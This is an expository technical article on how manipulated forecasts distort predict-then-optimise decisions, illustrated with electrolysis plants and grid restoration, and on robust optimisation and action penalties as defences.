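# Robust optimisation and distance penalties on decisions as defences against manipulated forecasts

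## Forecasts, decisions and how tampering reaches them

Predict-then-optimise makes decisions in two steps. A statistical or machine-learning model forecasts an unknown quantity, then an optimisation program (the optimiser) computes the action that would be best if the forecast were right. Planners use it to find routes, schedule power stations and manage investment portfolios, according to the survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023). Because the optimiser treats the forecast as correct, anyone who can alter the forecast can steer the action without touching the optimiser.

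One defence is to make forecasts harder to manipulate. Another is to add a penalty on the action to the objective that the optimiser minimises. A range penalty grows as an action moves further outside its permitted or usual range. A reference-action penalty grows as an action moves away from one that was optimal on the training data. The penalty weight sets the strength of either penalty. Both penalties are closely related to robust optimisation, which chooses the action that does best against the worst forecast error within a stated limit.

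### A factory and its power bill

An electrolysis plant can produce more when power is cheap, store the surplus and produce less when power is expensive. Kortmann and Cramer (2026), in *Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?*, simulate such plants. Their basic plant draws 1 megawatt (MW) in steady operation. It can drop to half that level or rise above it by a margin varied from 5 to 50 per cent, and its tank holds three hours of output. A neural network forecasts the next day's 24 hourly prices on the German market, and a solver then picks the cheapest 24 power levels at those prices. The levels must add up to the day's required output and respect the limits on storage and on the speed of change. With untampered forecasts for November 2024, the schedule cost 3.2 per cent less than steady operation at the smallest margin and 8.3 per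 cent less at the largest.

Write c for the true parameter, the quantity that decides what an action really costs: here, the prices the plant will end up paying. Nobody knows c when the plant has to commit to a schedule. The decision-maker sees the received forecast c̃, which somebody may have altered, and the forecast error is e = c̃ − c. If ĉ is the forecast that an untouched system would have delivered, the error splits into an honest part and the attacker's addition:

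e = (ĉ − c) + (c̃ − ĉ)

The decision-maker sees only c̃ and cannot tell the two parts apart.

The action z is the vector of quantities that the decision-maker sets, here the 24 power levels. The feasible set Z contains all permitted actions, while the feasible range of one component is the interval open to that component alone, such as 0.5 to 1.5 MW in a given hour. The bill is the inner product c·z, meaning each price times the power bought at that price, added up. Let z(c) be an action that minimises c·z over Z. The plant carries out z(c̃) when z(c) would have been best, and the difference in true cost is the decision regret:

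regret = c·z(c̃) − c·z(c)

Regret is never negative, because no permitted action is cheaper than z(c) at the true prices.

A plant with only two hours to plan can show how the quantities are related. The numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any published study.

| Term | Symbol | Two-hour example |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible set | Z | 2 MWh in total, 0.5 to 1.5 MWh in each hour |
| True parameter | c | (40, 60) euros per MWh |
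| Best action | z(c) | (1.5, 0.5), true cost €90 |
| Received forecast | c̃ | (55, 50) |
| Forecast error | e | (15, −10) |
| Chosen action | z(c̃) | (0.5, 1.5), true cost €110 |
| Decision regret | c·z(c̃) − c·z(c) | €20 |

Steady running at 1 MWh an hour would have cost €100, so this plant would have done better to ignore its forecast altogether.

In this example the unknown quantity affects the cost but not the constraints, as in almost all the work that Mandi and colleagues review. A false price can therefore make a plan expensive but cannot make it infeasible. A false load forecast can make a plan infeasible. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes grid operators who use a falsified load forecast to plan the return of supply after an outage, and whose plan may then be infeasible under the actual load. *Technical Report on Resilient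 and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) likewise notes that data passed between transmission and distribution networks set parameters in both the objective and the physical limits. This distinction matters for the range penalty because, if the optimiser already enforces every limit and the limits are correct, the penalty is always zero unless its designer chooses a usual range narrower than the permitted one. Both plans in the table lie inside the permitted range.

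### Norms, convex sets and linear programs

A norm measures the size of a vector. The sum norm ‖e‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the components, the Euclidean norm ‖e‖₂ is ordinary straight-line length, and the maximum norm ‖e‖∞ is the largest absolute value. For e = (15, −10), the three norms are 25, approximately 18, and exactly 15, respectively.

Every norm has a dual norm, which gives the largest inner product of a vector with any perturbation of size one. The sum norm and the maximum norm are each other's duals, and the Euclidean norm is its own. Dual norms convert a limit on price changes into a limit on cost changes. In the two-hour example, the two extreme plans differ by (1, −1), which has a sum norm of 2, so an attacker who can shift each price by at most ε can change the cost gap between the plans by at most 2ε. The gap at true prices is €20, so if the original forecast is perfect,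 the attacker cannot change the plan when ε is below €10 but can reverse it when ε is just above €10.

A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. If the factory's set of permitted schedules is convex, any blend of two permitted schedules is also permitted. A point outside a closed convex set has exactly one nearest point in the set (in the Euclidean norm), which gives "distance from the feasible set" a clear meaning. On-off switching makes the feasible set non-convex. One plant that Kortmann and Cramer model, a water electrolyser, may stand idle or run at 26.25 per cent or more of its nominal load, but may not run at a lower load.

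A linear program minimises a linear cost over a set defined by linear equations and inequalities. If the set is bounded, it is a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces and finitely many corners, and at least one corner is always optimal. As the forecast changes, the solver's answer therefore tends to stay at one corner and then jump to another. *Online Decision-Focused Learning* (Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues, 2025) treats this as an obstacle to training, because it leaves a learning algorithm no useful slope to follow. The paper adds a smooth term to the decision problem. Giving this term more weight makes the answer smoother but moves it further from the true optimum. Choosing the weight of a distance penalty involves a similar trade-off.

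There are two ways to train the forecaster. Two-stage learning trains it for accuracy, typically by minimising the squared error ‖ĉ − c‖₂², and uses the optimiser only afterwards. Decision-focused learning trains it to minimise the regret of the decisions that its forecasts produce. These aims can conflict, because a more accurate forecast can lead to a worse decision. In an example from Mandi and colleagues, the task is to choose the better of two items worth 2.5 and 3. Forecasting the better item at 30 is a large error but still leads to the right choice, while forecasting it at 2.4 is a much smaller error that leads to the wrong one. Neither method, in its standard form, accounts for data tampering.

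### Where tampering enters

An attacker can get at the forecaster's inputs, at the forecast on its way to the optimiser, or at the training data.

Attackers can tamper with a forecaster's inputs once it is trained and in use, which security researchers call evasion. This can be fairly easy, because many inputs come from outside the organisation. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* considers attackers who alter publicly sourced weather data. Kortmann and Cramer alter the inputs of their price model, which are the previous day's prices and forecasts of demand, wind and solar output. Most of the change is to the solar and onshore wind figures. They then remove negative values and any solar power at night, which would reveal the attack.

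An attacker may also alter the forecast in transit, so that the optimiser reads something different even though the forecaster works properly. The closest studies concern live price signals rather than forecasts, but the structure is the same. *Attenuating the Impact of Integrity Attacks on Real-Time Pricing in Smart Grids* (2014) writes the received price as the true price plus an arbitrary signal, equivalent to c̃ = c + e, and notes that this covers both rescaled and out-of-date prices. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (2024) lists such pricing attacks among the threats it covers. These attacks can require extensive access, however. *Impact of integrity attacks on real-time pricing in smart grids* (2016) gives the example of an intruder who controls routers in the grid's communication network and also holds the encryption keys. Consistency checks can also miss falsified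 data. The *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* shows how falsified grid measurements that still agree with one another pass the usual test for bad data.

Poisoning corrupts a forecaster's training data, so its forecasts can be wrong even when all the inputs it forecasts from are clean. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned linear regression models on health-care, loan and property data. One of their attacks needs only limited knowledge of the training process.

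Both penalties apply to the action after the forecast has arrived, so they work the same way whether the manipulation came through the weather data or over the network. Poisoning is harder to defend against. A range penalty can still help if its range comes from the equipment's specification, but it helps much less if somebody estimated the usual range from poisoned records. The reference-action penalty is more exposed because its reference action, z0, was optimal on the training data. An attacker who corrupts the price records can move z0, and the penalty then holds the plant close to a plan the attacker helped choose. Computing z0 from separately kept invoices would avoid this. These conclusions are deduced from where the penalties sit in the pipeline and are not experimental findings.

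### What the attacker can change and what the attacker knows

The attack budget is the largest change the attacker can make, measured in a stated norm. Kortmann and Cramer apply this budget to the forecaster's inputs, on a scale where 1.0 is roughly one standard deviation. They treat 0.1 as the largest change a human operator would overlook, but this is a rough guide because they chose it by inspecting the altered inputs, not by running a detector.

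A guarantee about the action requires a limit on how far tampering can move the forecast, ‖c̃ − ĉ‖ ≤ ε, but a small change in the inputs can cause a large change in the forecast. If the forecast changes by at most L per unit of change in the inputs, limiting the input change to δ limits the forecast change to Lδ. For a neural network, it may be hard to prove that L is small enough to be useful.

Honest error reduces the safety margin before any attack begins. In the two-hour example, a perfect forecast is overturned only by a shift of more than €10, but an honest forecast of (47, 53) is overturned by a shift of just over €3. The size of this error is often uncertain too. *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization* (2026) contrasts predictions that have no reliable error margin with classical estimates, such as the average of a well-kept sample, which often come with error margins.

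As for knowledge, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows the whole system, including any defences, and black-box if the attacker knows little or nothing about it beyond perhaps the answers it returns to queries. Gray-box attacks fall in between. A predict-then-optimise system has two parts to know about:

- An attacker who knows only the forecaster can compute which inputs move the forecast most, but has to guess what that does to the plan.
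- An attacker who knows only the optimiser can work out which false prices would hurt, but needs some way to deliver them, most obviously by replacing the forecast in transit.
- Knowing both, the attacker can trace regret all the way back to the inputs.
- Knowing neither leaves trial and error, or an attack on a substitute model.

Kortmann and Cramer assume an attacker with full knowledge of the forecaster, but point out that real attackers will often lack it. It would be unwise to rely on attackers remaining ignorant. *Preventing Model Extraction in Contextual Linear Optimization* (2026) deals with outsiders who reconstruct the prediction model by observing the circumstances and the decisions taken. It proposes perturbing the decisions slightly, with expected regret growing at most in proportion to the perturbation.

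### Wrong forecasts and bad decisions

An attacker may want inaccurate forecasts, meaning a large e, or bad decisions, meaning large regret. The best attack for one purpose can be a poor attack for the other. In the two-hour example, a forecast of (70, 90) is further from the truth than (55, 50) in every norm above, yet it leads to the best plan and no regret.

Kortmann and Cramer try both kinds of attack. Their untargeted attack pushes the forecast as far as it can from its original value. Their "mirror" attack aims at a price profile flipped around the day's average and stretched threefold, so that an hour €20 above the average should appear €60 below it. The untargeted attack distorted the forecasts two to three times as much, but the mirror attack cost the plant more. Part of their explanation is that rescaling all prices leaves the solution of a linear program unchanged. A uniform shift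 doesn't change the best schedule either, because the plant must buy the same total amount whatever the schedule, so adding €30 to every hour adds the same sum to every plan.

Earlier attacks on time-series forecasts mostly steered the prediction towards a chosen target. *Adversarial attacks against Bayesian forecasting dynamic models* (2021) instead builds the attack around the decision that the defender will take from the forecast. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, compares an attack that follows the slope of the prediction error with one that follows the slope of the regret. On a knapsack task (choosing the most valuable items that fit a capacity), the forecasters with the lowest initial regret stood up best to the attack on accuracy and worst to the attack on decisions. On portfolio and route-finding tasks, the forecasters generally held up well against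 both attacks, so the knapsack result is not a general rule.

Some attackers want only to profit. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (2023) mentions manipulating forecasts to influence energy markets, which requires a particular false forecast, not necessarily the most damaging one. That forecast must still fit within the budget, so it cannot cause more regret than an attacker with the same access could cause by aiming for maximum regret. A defence that limits worst-case regret therefore also limits the damage these attackers can do.

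## How a tampered forecast turns into a costly decision

Altered inputs cause financial harm only if they change the forecast and the new forecast changes the decision. How much the forecast changes depends on how sensitive the forecaster is to its inputs. How much the decision then changes depends on the shape of the feasible set, and even a large change in the forecast can leave the decision the same.

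### From inputs to forecast

When the forecaster is linear, its sensitivity can be calculated exactly. Suppose it computes ĉ = Hx, where x is the vector of inputs and H is a fixed matrix. Adding a to the inputs then adds Ha to the forecast. Among all input changes of Euclidean length one, the largest possible ‖Ha‖₂ is the largest singular value of H, and the attacker achieves it by choosing the corresponding right singular vector as a. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, use this result to study Spacetime, a neural forecaster built from state-space models, which keep an internal state, update it with every new observation and compute the forecast from it. The formula is exact for Spacetime only if the network's nonlinear layers do nothing, but it shows how an unstable update can make this kind of forecaster fragile. If a disturbance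 grows from step to step, the possible forecast change can grow exponentially with the length of the input history or with the number of steps forecast.

The effect of an attack on real data varies widely. Anand and Pappas attacked Spacetime forecasters by following the slope of the prediction error and stopping before a detector would raise the alarm. The average error rose almost sixfold on San Francisco traffic data, by about 14 per cent on river flows and by only 0.3 per cent on US births. Their second attack, which needs no access to the model, rescales the recent history by a factor chosen to stay below the alarm threshold. It more than doubled the error on births, from about 379 to 922. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster is insensitive, because a better attack may exist.

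Weather models are a natural target because price models use wind, solar and demand forecasts, which all depend on the weather. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025) attacked GenCast, Google's machine-learning weather forecaster, which starts from a global grid of more than 5 million values at each time step. They limited the noise they added to 0.25 per cent of the normal uncertainty in those values, which they consider a conservative estimate of what someone controlling a single weather satellite could add. For 100 randomly chosen populated places, they altered the data two days before the target time. At the full noise limit they could raise the forecast wind speed by 30.7 metres per second on average, the temperature by 24.6 °C, or twelve-hour rainfall by 221 millimetres. About a third of that noise was enough to produce a false extreme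 of wind or temperature.

The same method can hide real events. Imgrund and his co-authors removed Cyclone Amphan's rain from the forecast for the region it hit in 2020, and shifted Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans. Detection rates stayed below 3.1 per cent even under conditions that favoured the defender. The attack requires full knowledge of the model, which is realistic because developers generally publish the leading weather models. But the attack alters the assembled grid directly, while someone who controlled a satellite would have to get false readings through the process that merges them with data from many other sources.

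Random noise changes a forecast far less than deliberate tampering does. *Forecasting Fails* (2025) reports that the average forecast of FourCastNet, another neural weather model, stays close to the original when small random noise is added to its starting conditions. This is partly because averaging several forecasts cancels some of the noise, but there is also a geometric reason. If a single forecast number responds linearly to n inputs, a random input change typically moves it only about 1/√n as much as the worst change of the same Euclidean length. With 5 million inputs, the worst change has more than 2,000 times the effect of a typical random one. This figure comes from a simple derivation for a linear model, and weather models are not linear, so it is only indicative. It still explains how a forecasting model can be steady under ordinary measurement noise but highly vulnerable to deliberately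 designed noise.

### Corners, thresholds and jumps

Suppose the two-hour plant must now buy 10 MWh and can split the purchase between the hours in any way. The feasible set Z contains every plan with z₁ + z₂ = 10 and z₁, z₂ ≥ 0. It is a line segment with corners (10, 0) and (0, 10). True prices are again 40 and 60 euros per MWh, so the best plan is to buy everything in the first hour for €400. These numbers are again illustrative.

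| Received forecast c̃ | Forecast error e | Chosen plan | True cost | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 60) | (0, 0) | (10, 0) | €400 | €0 |
| (49, 51) | (9, −9) | (10, 0) | €400 | €0 |
| (51, 49) | (11, −11) | (0, 10) | €600 | €200 |
| (60, 40) | (20, −20) | (0, 10) | €600 | €200 |
| (20, 40) | (−20, −20) | (10, 0) | €400 | €0 |

The forecasts (60, 40) and (20, 40) have errors of equal size in the sum, Euclidean and maximum norms, but one costs the plant €200 and the other costs nothing, because only the difference between the two prices affects the plan.

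In a linear program, the reduced cost of an edge is how much the total cost rises per unit moved along it from the current corner. Moving along the only edge here shifts purchases from the first hour to the second, in the direction d = (−1, 1), so the reduced cost at true prices is c·d = 60 − 40 = €20 per MWh. A corner is optimal as long as no edge from it has a negative reduced cost.

Zhang, Amin and Perakis (2026), in *Reduced Cost Influence Functions for Predict-then-Optimize under Noisy Data*, call the set of cost vectors that satisfy this condition for a given corner an optimality cone. They measure the distance from a cost vector to the boundary of its cone by dividing each reduced cost by the length of its edge direction and taking the smallest result. In the example, this distance is 20/√2, or about 14.1, in the Euclidean norm. If the attack budget instead limits the change in each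 price separately, the edge direction is measured in the dual norm, and the distance becomes 20/2, which is the €10 threshold. Regret is zero while the forecast stays inside the cone, however large the error, but the plan switches to another corner as soon as the forecast crosses the boundary.

A full day's schedule has 24 prices and many corners, and the plans at neighbouring corners may differ in only a few hours. Losses therefore build up in steps as an attack crosses successive thresholds, less suddenly than in the two-hour plant. Even in these larger problems, a large forecast error may leave the optimal plan unchanged while a smaller one crosses a boundary and causes substantial regret. *Beyond Prediction Residuals* (Zhao, Jiang and Qi, 2026) criticises safety margins based on the size of past forecast errors for this reason. This reasoning assumes that the forecast affects only costs,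 because a forecast that enters the constraints moves the corners themselves.

Rescaling all prices leaves the plant's best plan unchanged, so some powerful attacks on forecasts would have little effect on it. The attack that did so well on the births data rescales the input history, and a forecaster that behaves almost linearly will produce a forecast rescaled by nearly the same factor. Against a price forecaster, the attack could cause an enormous forecast error but hardly alter the schedule. Nobody appears to have tried it on a factory, so this is a deduction from the two results.

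An attacker who changes the forecaster's inputs must also find a harmful forecast that the forecaster can be made to produce. *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (2025) examines this problem in a system that derives cyclone tracks from the output of GraphCast, a neural weather model. The attack first finds a false weather forecast that would give the desired track, then searches for input changes that would make GraphCast produce that forecast, though sometimes no permitted change will. An attacker who replaces the forecast on its way to the optimiser does not have this problem.

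### The undefended regret bound

Two facts are enough to limit the regret of an optimiser that has no defence. The true parameter is c = c̃ − e, by the definition of the forecast error. And the chosen action is the cheapest one at the received forecast, so c̃·z(c̃) ≤ c̃·z(c). Putting the first fact into the definition of regret gives

regret = c̃·[z(c̃) − z(c)] + e·[z(c) − z(c̃)]

By the second fact, the first term is zero or negative. Dropping it can only make the right-hand side larger, which leaves

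regret ≤ e·[z(c) − z(c̃)] ≤ ‖e‖ · ‖z(c) − z(c̃)‖\*

where the star marks the dual norm. In words, regret is at most the size of the forecast error times the distance between the best action and the chosen one.

For the forecast (60, 40), the error is 20 in the maximum norm and the two plans are 20 apart in the sum norm, so the bound is €400, twice the actual regret of €200. The €200 difference is the dropped term, which is how much cheaper the wrong plan looks than the right one at the forecast prices. If the forecast is only just past the threshold, say (50.01, 49.99), the wrong plan looks only 20 cents cheaper and the bound is €200.20, but the regret is still €200. The bound therefore cannot be improved in general. The attacker also gains nothing by pushing the forecast further, because the smallest error that changes the plan does as much harm as any larger one and is harder to notice.

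Nobody can calculate this bound in advance, because it contains the best action z(c). Replacing the distance with the diameter D of the feasible set, the largest distance between any two permitted actions, removes z(c) but loosens the bound. *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization* (Hu, Kallus and Mao, 2020) proves a bound of this kind. It limits expected regret to at most 2B times the expected Euclidean forecast error, where B is an upper limit on the Euclidean length of any permitted action. Applying the formula to the harmless forecast (20, 40), with B = 10, gives a limit of about €566, although the true regret is zero. The bound is correct but gives little information about the regret on any particular day.

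Adding the forecaster to the bound completes the chain. With δ again limiting the change in the inputs, and L the forecast's response to each unit of it,

regret ≤ (‖ĉ − c‖ + Lδ) · D

Here ‖ĉ − c‖ is the forecast's error without tampering. Making the forecaster more robust reduces L, while a penalty on the action limits how far a false forecast can move the plan. The penalty needs a separate bound because the derivation above assumes that the optimiser picks the lowest-cost action at the received forecast, which it no longer does when its objective includes a penalty.

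### One bad day and the average day

The bound grows in proportion to the error, but the average loss grows more slowly while errors are small. *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization* (Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith, 2026) calls the boundaries between optimality cones walls. An error of size ε can change the plan only when the cost vector lies within roughly ε of a wall, which happens on a share of days roughly proportional to ε. When the error does push the vector across a wall, the resulting loss is also proportional to ε, so the average regret is proportional to ε². In the paper's simulations on feasible sets shaped like a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, the measured exponents lay between 1.98 and 2.02.

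Suppose the price gap between the plant's two hours is equally likely to be anywhere from −€40 to €40, and that the untouched forecast is perfect. An attacker who can shift each price by €1 can shift the gap by €2 and so flip the plan on 5 per cent of days. The average loss on those days is €10, which comes to 50 cents a day over the whole period. With a budget of €2 per price, the attacker can flip the plan on 10 per cent of days at an average loss of €20, or €2 a day overall. Doubling the budget has quadrupled the damage. (These numbers are again illustrative and come from no published study.)

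That is reassuring for a plant facing a small but constant attack, but less so if the attacker can wait. On a day when the gap is just under €2, the €1 attack costs the plant almost €20, so an attacker who strikes only on such days does damage in proportion to the budget. The square law also holds only if the untouched forecast is right on average. An attacker who knows the coming prices better than the forecaster can look for days when the forecast is close to a wall and the true prices are not. A tiny change to the forecast can then be very expensive.

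### What the attacks cost four electrolysis plants

Kortmann and Cramer use real German prices to trace how a tampered forecast leads to a costly decision. Their forecaster is a small convolutional neural network (a type that detects local patterns in its input) with 374,000 parameters. They trained it on day-ahead prices from 2023 and 2024, keeping November 2024 aside for testing.

Both attacks change the inputs in ten small steps and keep every input within a set distance, called the attack rate, of its original value. The untargeted attack caused larger forecast errors than the mirror attack, which aims at an inverted price profile, but the basic plant still kept 90 to 95 per cent of its savings under it at an attack rate of 0.1 and more than 70 per cent at 0.5. The mirror attack eliminated the savings at 0.5.

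Corner-switching accounts for the difference. Each corner in a linear program corresponds to a selection of variables called a basis. Kortmann and Cramer measured how much of the basis each attack replaced, and the mirror attack replaced more than the untargeted one. At the highest attack rate, about 45 per cent of the basis changed in the most flexible plant and only 5 per cent in the least flexible one. More flexible plants lost more money, but up to an attack rate of about 0.25 all the plants lost a similar share of their savings. One would expect this from the regret bound, since a larger feasible set increases both how much the plant can save and how much harm the attacker can do.

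The attack's effect also depends on the season. Kortmann and Cramer retrained the forecaster for each month of 2024 and attacked the most flexible plant at a rate of 0.5. Flexible operation was still worthwhile in summer but lost almost all of its advantage in winter. They attribute this to solar power, which gives summer prices a strong daily shape that is hard for the mirror attack to invert.

They then modelled four industrial processes. The table gives the saving each achieved in November 2024 compared with steady operation, and the costs that the mirror attack added. The last column is calculated from the others.

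| Electrolysis process | Normal power | Saving without attack | Added cost, rate 0.05 | Added cost, rate 0.1 | Added cost, rate 0.5 | Share of saving lost at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 15 MW | €81,000 | €1,200 | €2,900 | €60,400 | 3.6% |
| Chlor-alkali | 2.3 MW | €9,000 | €100 | €600 | €8,000 | 6.7% |
| Aluminium | 90 MW | €305,000 | €3,500 | €16,800 | €401,500 | 5.5% |
| Water | 100 MW | €896,000 | €10,100 | €40,900 | €785,500 | 4.6% |

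All four processes kept more than 90 per cent of their savings at attack rates up to 0.1. Above a rate of 0.375, the aluminium plant did worse than if it had ignored prices and run steadily, and at 0.5 it was €96,500 worse off for the month. Kortmann and Cramer found no sign that the water electrolyser's non-convex feasible set made it more or less vulnerable.

The costs grow roughly as the square law suggests. Doubling the attack rate from 0.05 to 0.1 should quadruple the added cost. The added cost rose almost exactly fourfold for the water electrolyser, nearly fivefold for aluminium and by a factor of 2.4 for copper, while the chlor-alkali figures are too heavily rounded to tell. Raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 should multiply the added cost by 25, and the actual factors range from 13 to 24. These results barely test the theory, because the agreement is loose, the data cover a single month,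 and the attack rate measures the change in the inputs, not in the forecast.

### Is a defence worth paying for?

At attack rates that a human operator might overlook, the losses are modest. The aluminium plant's loss of €16,800 is about a quarter of one per cent of its monthly power bill. A penalty on the action also costs money, because it makes the plan less responsive to prices every day, even when nobody attacks. If the penalty costs the plant more than 5.5 per cent of its savings, the plant would be better off accepting a permanent mirror attack at a rate of 0.1, even if the penalty would have blocked that attack completely. If attacks occur in only one month out of ten, the break-even point falls to about half a per cent of savings. For a plant like this, only a very cheap defence makes sense against small attacks of this type.

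These figures probably understate what an attacker can do, which strengthens the case for a defence. The mirror attack is a rule of thumb, and its ten steps only approach the inverted profile. It does not calculate which false prices would hurt the schedule most, as an attack that follows the slope of the regret would try to do. Kortmann and Cramer expect that more sophisticated targeted attacks could cause larger losses. However, they assume an attacker who knows the forecaster fully.

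The limit of 0.1 is more doubtful, because it relies on somebody noticing oddities such as sudden jumps in the wind forecast. If nobody looks at a plant's inputs, its owner should compare the cost of a defence with the figures for a rate of 0.5, where the water electrolyser loses most of a €896,000 saving in one month. For large attacks, an automatic check on the inputs may well be cheaper than a penalty, and Kortmann and Cramer recommend research on such checks.

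But input checks could fail if the tampering happens further upstream. Imgrund and his co-authors made almost undetectable changes to weather observations, which led GenCast to produce false forecasts of storms weakening plausibly. A wind or solar forecast computed from such weather might contain no jumps for an operator to spot, and the operator would have no untouched version to compare it with. It is unknown whether false weather of this kind could invert a day's prices. If it could, the plant could suffer the larger losses in the table without any of the warning signs that Kortmann and Cramer rely on.

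## Robust optimisation: choosing the action for the worst plausible forecast

Robust optimisation replaces the single received forecast with an uncertainty set U, which contains every value that the true parameter might plausibly have, and looks for the action with the lowest worst-case cost over the set:

minimise over z in Z: the maximum of c·z over all c in U

*Theory and applications of Robust Optimization* (Bertsimas, Brown and Caramanis, 2010) contrasts robust optimisation, which needs only a set of possible values for the unknown quantity, with stochastic optimisation, which needs a probability distribution over them. Robust optimisation suits a tampered forecast because nobody has a reliable distribution for what an attacker will do, though there may be a known limit on what the attacker can change. The set surrounds the received forecast c̃ and must be large enough to cover both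 the honest forecast's error and the attacker's change. If an attacker can shift a price by €10 and the honest forecast can be off by €5, the set needs a radius of €15.

### From a worst case to an ordinary optimisation problem

The min-max problem seems to require checking infinitely many price vectors. For a linear cost, a short derivation avoids this. Let U contain every vector c̃ + u with ‖u‖ ≤ ρ. The worst cost of an action z is then

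max (c̃ + u)·z = c̃·z + max u·z = c̃·z + ρ‖z‖\*

The last step uses the definition of the dual norm, scaled up from perturbations of size one to perturbations of size ρ. The robust counterpart is therefore

minimise over z in Z: c̃·z + ρ‖z‖\*

This is the original problem plus a penalty on the action, weighted by the radius of the set.

The extra term in the worst-case cost depends on which norm limits the forecast error. If each price can be wrong by up to ρ (a limit on the maximum norm), the term is ρ times the total amount bought. If the Euclidean length of the error is at most ρ, the term is ρ times the Euclidean length of the plan, which for a given total is smallest when the same amount is bought every hour. If the absolute errors sum to at most ρ, the worst case puts the whole error on the hour with the largest purchase, so the term is ρ times that purchase.

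The same derivation works for a constraint. Imagine a grid operator who is restoring supply after an outage. The operator reconnects a share z_j of each district j, the forecast loads form a vector ā, and the total load must not exceed the generating capacity b. The constraint a·z ≤ b holds for every load vector a within ρ of ā exactly when

ā·z + ρ‖z‖\* ≤ b

In robust optimisation, the extra term is a safety margin. *Robust linear optimization under general norms* (2004) gives the robust counterpart of a linear program for any norm.

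Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (1998), in *Robust Convex Optimization*, require the constraints to hold for all data in the uncertainty set. They point out in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs* that this also covers uncertain costs. One can minimise a number t subject to c·z ≤ t for every c in U, which moves the uncertainty from the objective into a constraint.

### Box, ellipsoid and budget

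Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, replaced the usual inequalities with the requirement that one set contain another. In his model, each column of the constraint matrix can be any vector in a given set. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski explain that this amounts to giving every coefficient its worst possible value at once, and call it "extremely conservative". The corresponding uncertainty set is a box, where each error can reach its own limit d_j regardless of the others.

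Ben-Tal and Nemirovski prefer an ellipsoid. They divide each error by its limit d_j and require the squares of the results to add up to at most Ω². Many coefficients can then be slightly wrong, or a few can be very wrong, but they cannot all be at their limits unless Ω is large. The robust counterpart is a second-order cone program, in which some constraints limit the Euclidean length of a vector. Standard interior-point algorithms solve these programs with about the same theoretical effort as linear programs of similar size.

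Bertsimas and Sim (2004) devised the budgeted set, which allows at most Γ of the n uncertain coefficients to deviate, each by no more than its limit. With Γ = 0 the decision-maker trusts the forecast completely, and with Γ = n the set is the box again. Bertsimas and colleagues show that linear programming duality can replace the combinatorial search for the worst Γ coefficients with a few extra variables and linear constraints.

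The table compares the sets using the example of the grid operator reconnecting 100 districts, each with a forecast load of 1 MW that could be wrong by 0.2 MW. The last column gives the spare capacity the operator must hold. The figures are illustrative and are calculated from the formulas in the table.

| Uncertainty set | Term added to the cost or constraint | Resulting problem | Reserve for 100 districts |
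|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Sum of all d_j\|z_j\| | Linear program | 20 MW |
| Ellipsoid, Ω = 3 | Ω times the square root of the sum of (d_j z_j)² | Second-order cone program | 6 MW |
| Budgeted, Γ = 30 | Sum of the 30 largest d_j\|z_j\| | Linear program | 6 MW |

*Robust limit analysis theory for computing worst-case limit loads under uncertainties* (2022), a structural engineering study, also finds that the box is the most cautious set and that the ellipsoid is less cautious but leads to a more complex problem.

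The type of problem matters more when the plan includes on-off decisions. Goldberg, Poss and Shtern (2025) note in *Smooth Uncertainty Sets* that, with whole-number variables, nonlinear problems are harder for commercial solvers than linear ones. A plant that can stand idle, such as the water electrolyser that Kortmann and Cramer model, would therefore be easier to schedule with a box or a budgeted set. Some uncertainty sets make easy problems very hard. Finding the route with the shortest worst-case travel time is NP-hard even with only two scenarios for the travel times, which means that no efficient general method is known. For n yes-or-no choices with a budgeted set on the costs, however, Bertsimas and Sim's method solves the original problem at most n + 1 times.

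### Why the probability bounds do not cover an attacker

The operator can save 14 MW of reserve because independent errors mostly cancel out. If each of the 100 loads is 0.2 MW too high or too low at random, the total is typically wrong by about 2 MW, not 20. Bertsimas and Sim turn this into a bound. If a plan satisfies the constraint for every case in the budgeted set, the probability that the real coefficients violate it is at most

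exp(−Γ²/2n)

With n = 100, a reserve of 4 MW (Γ = 20) keeps the chance of an overload below about 13.5 per cent, and 6 MW (Γ = 30) keeps it below about 1.1 per cent. The ellipsoid has a similar bound, exp(−Ω²/2), which also gives about 1.1 per cent at Ω = 3.

Both bounds assume that the errors are independent and centred on zero. The budgeted bound also assumes that each error is as likely to be positive as negative. An attacker has no reason to satisfy any of these conditions. If an attacker understates each of the 100 loads by 0.2 MW, the forecast total is 20 MW too low and a 6 MW reserve falls 14 MW short. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about robust optimisation to do this.

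The ellipsoid can even exclude every possible outcome. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski show this with shares whose returns are each either at the top or at the bottom of their range, when there are more than 36 shares and the radius is 6. They intend this, because the set is designed only to make bad luck unlikely, and the chance of a return below the promised level is still less than one in ten million. But an attacker who can choose among the possible outcomes can choose one outside the ellipsoid.

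Some bounds allow the errors to depend on one another, but they require a much larger set. Bertsimas and colleagues report one that uses only the mean and covariance of the coefficients. It limits the probability of a violation to 1/(1 + Δ²), where Δ is the radius in standard deviations, so a limit of 0.011 requires a radius of about 9.4. Goldberg and colleagues use an inequality that covers the whole error vector at once. For 24 hourly prices and 99 per cent confidence, it requires a radius of about 49 standard deviations. These bounds still rely on a mean and covariance that describe future errors, and an attack can change both.

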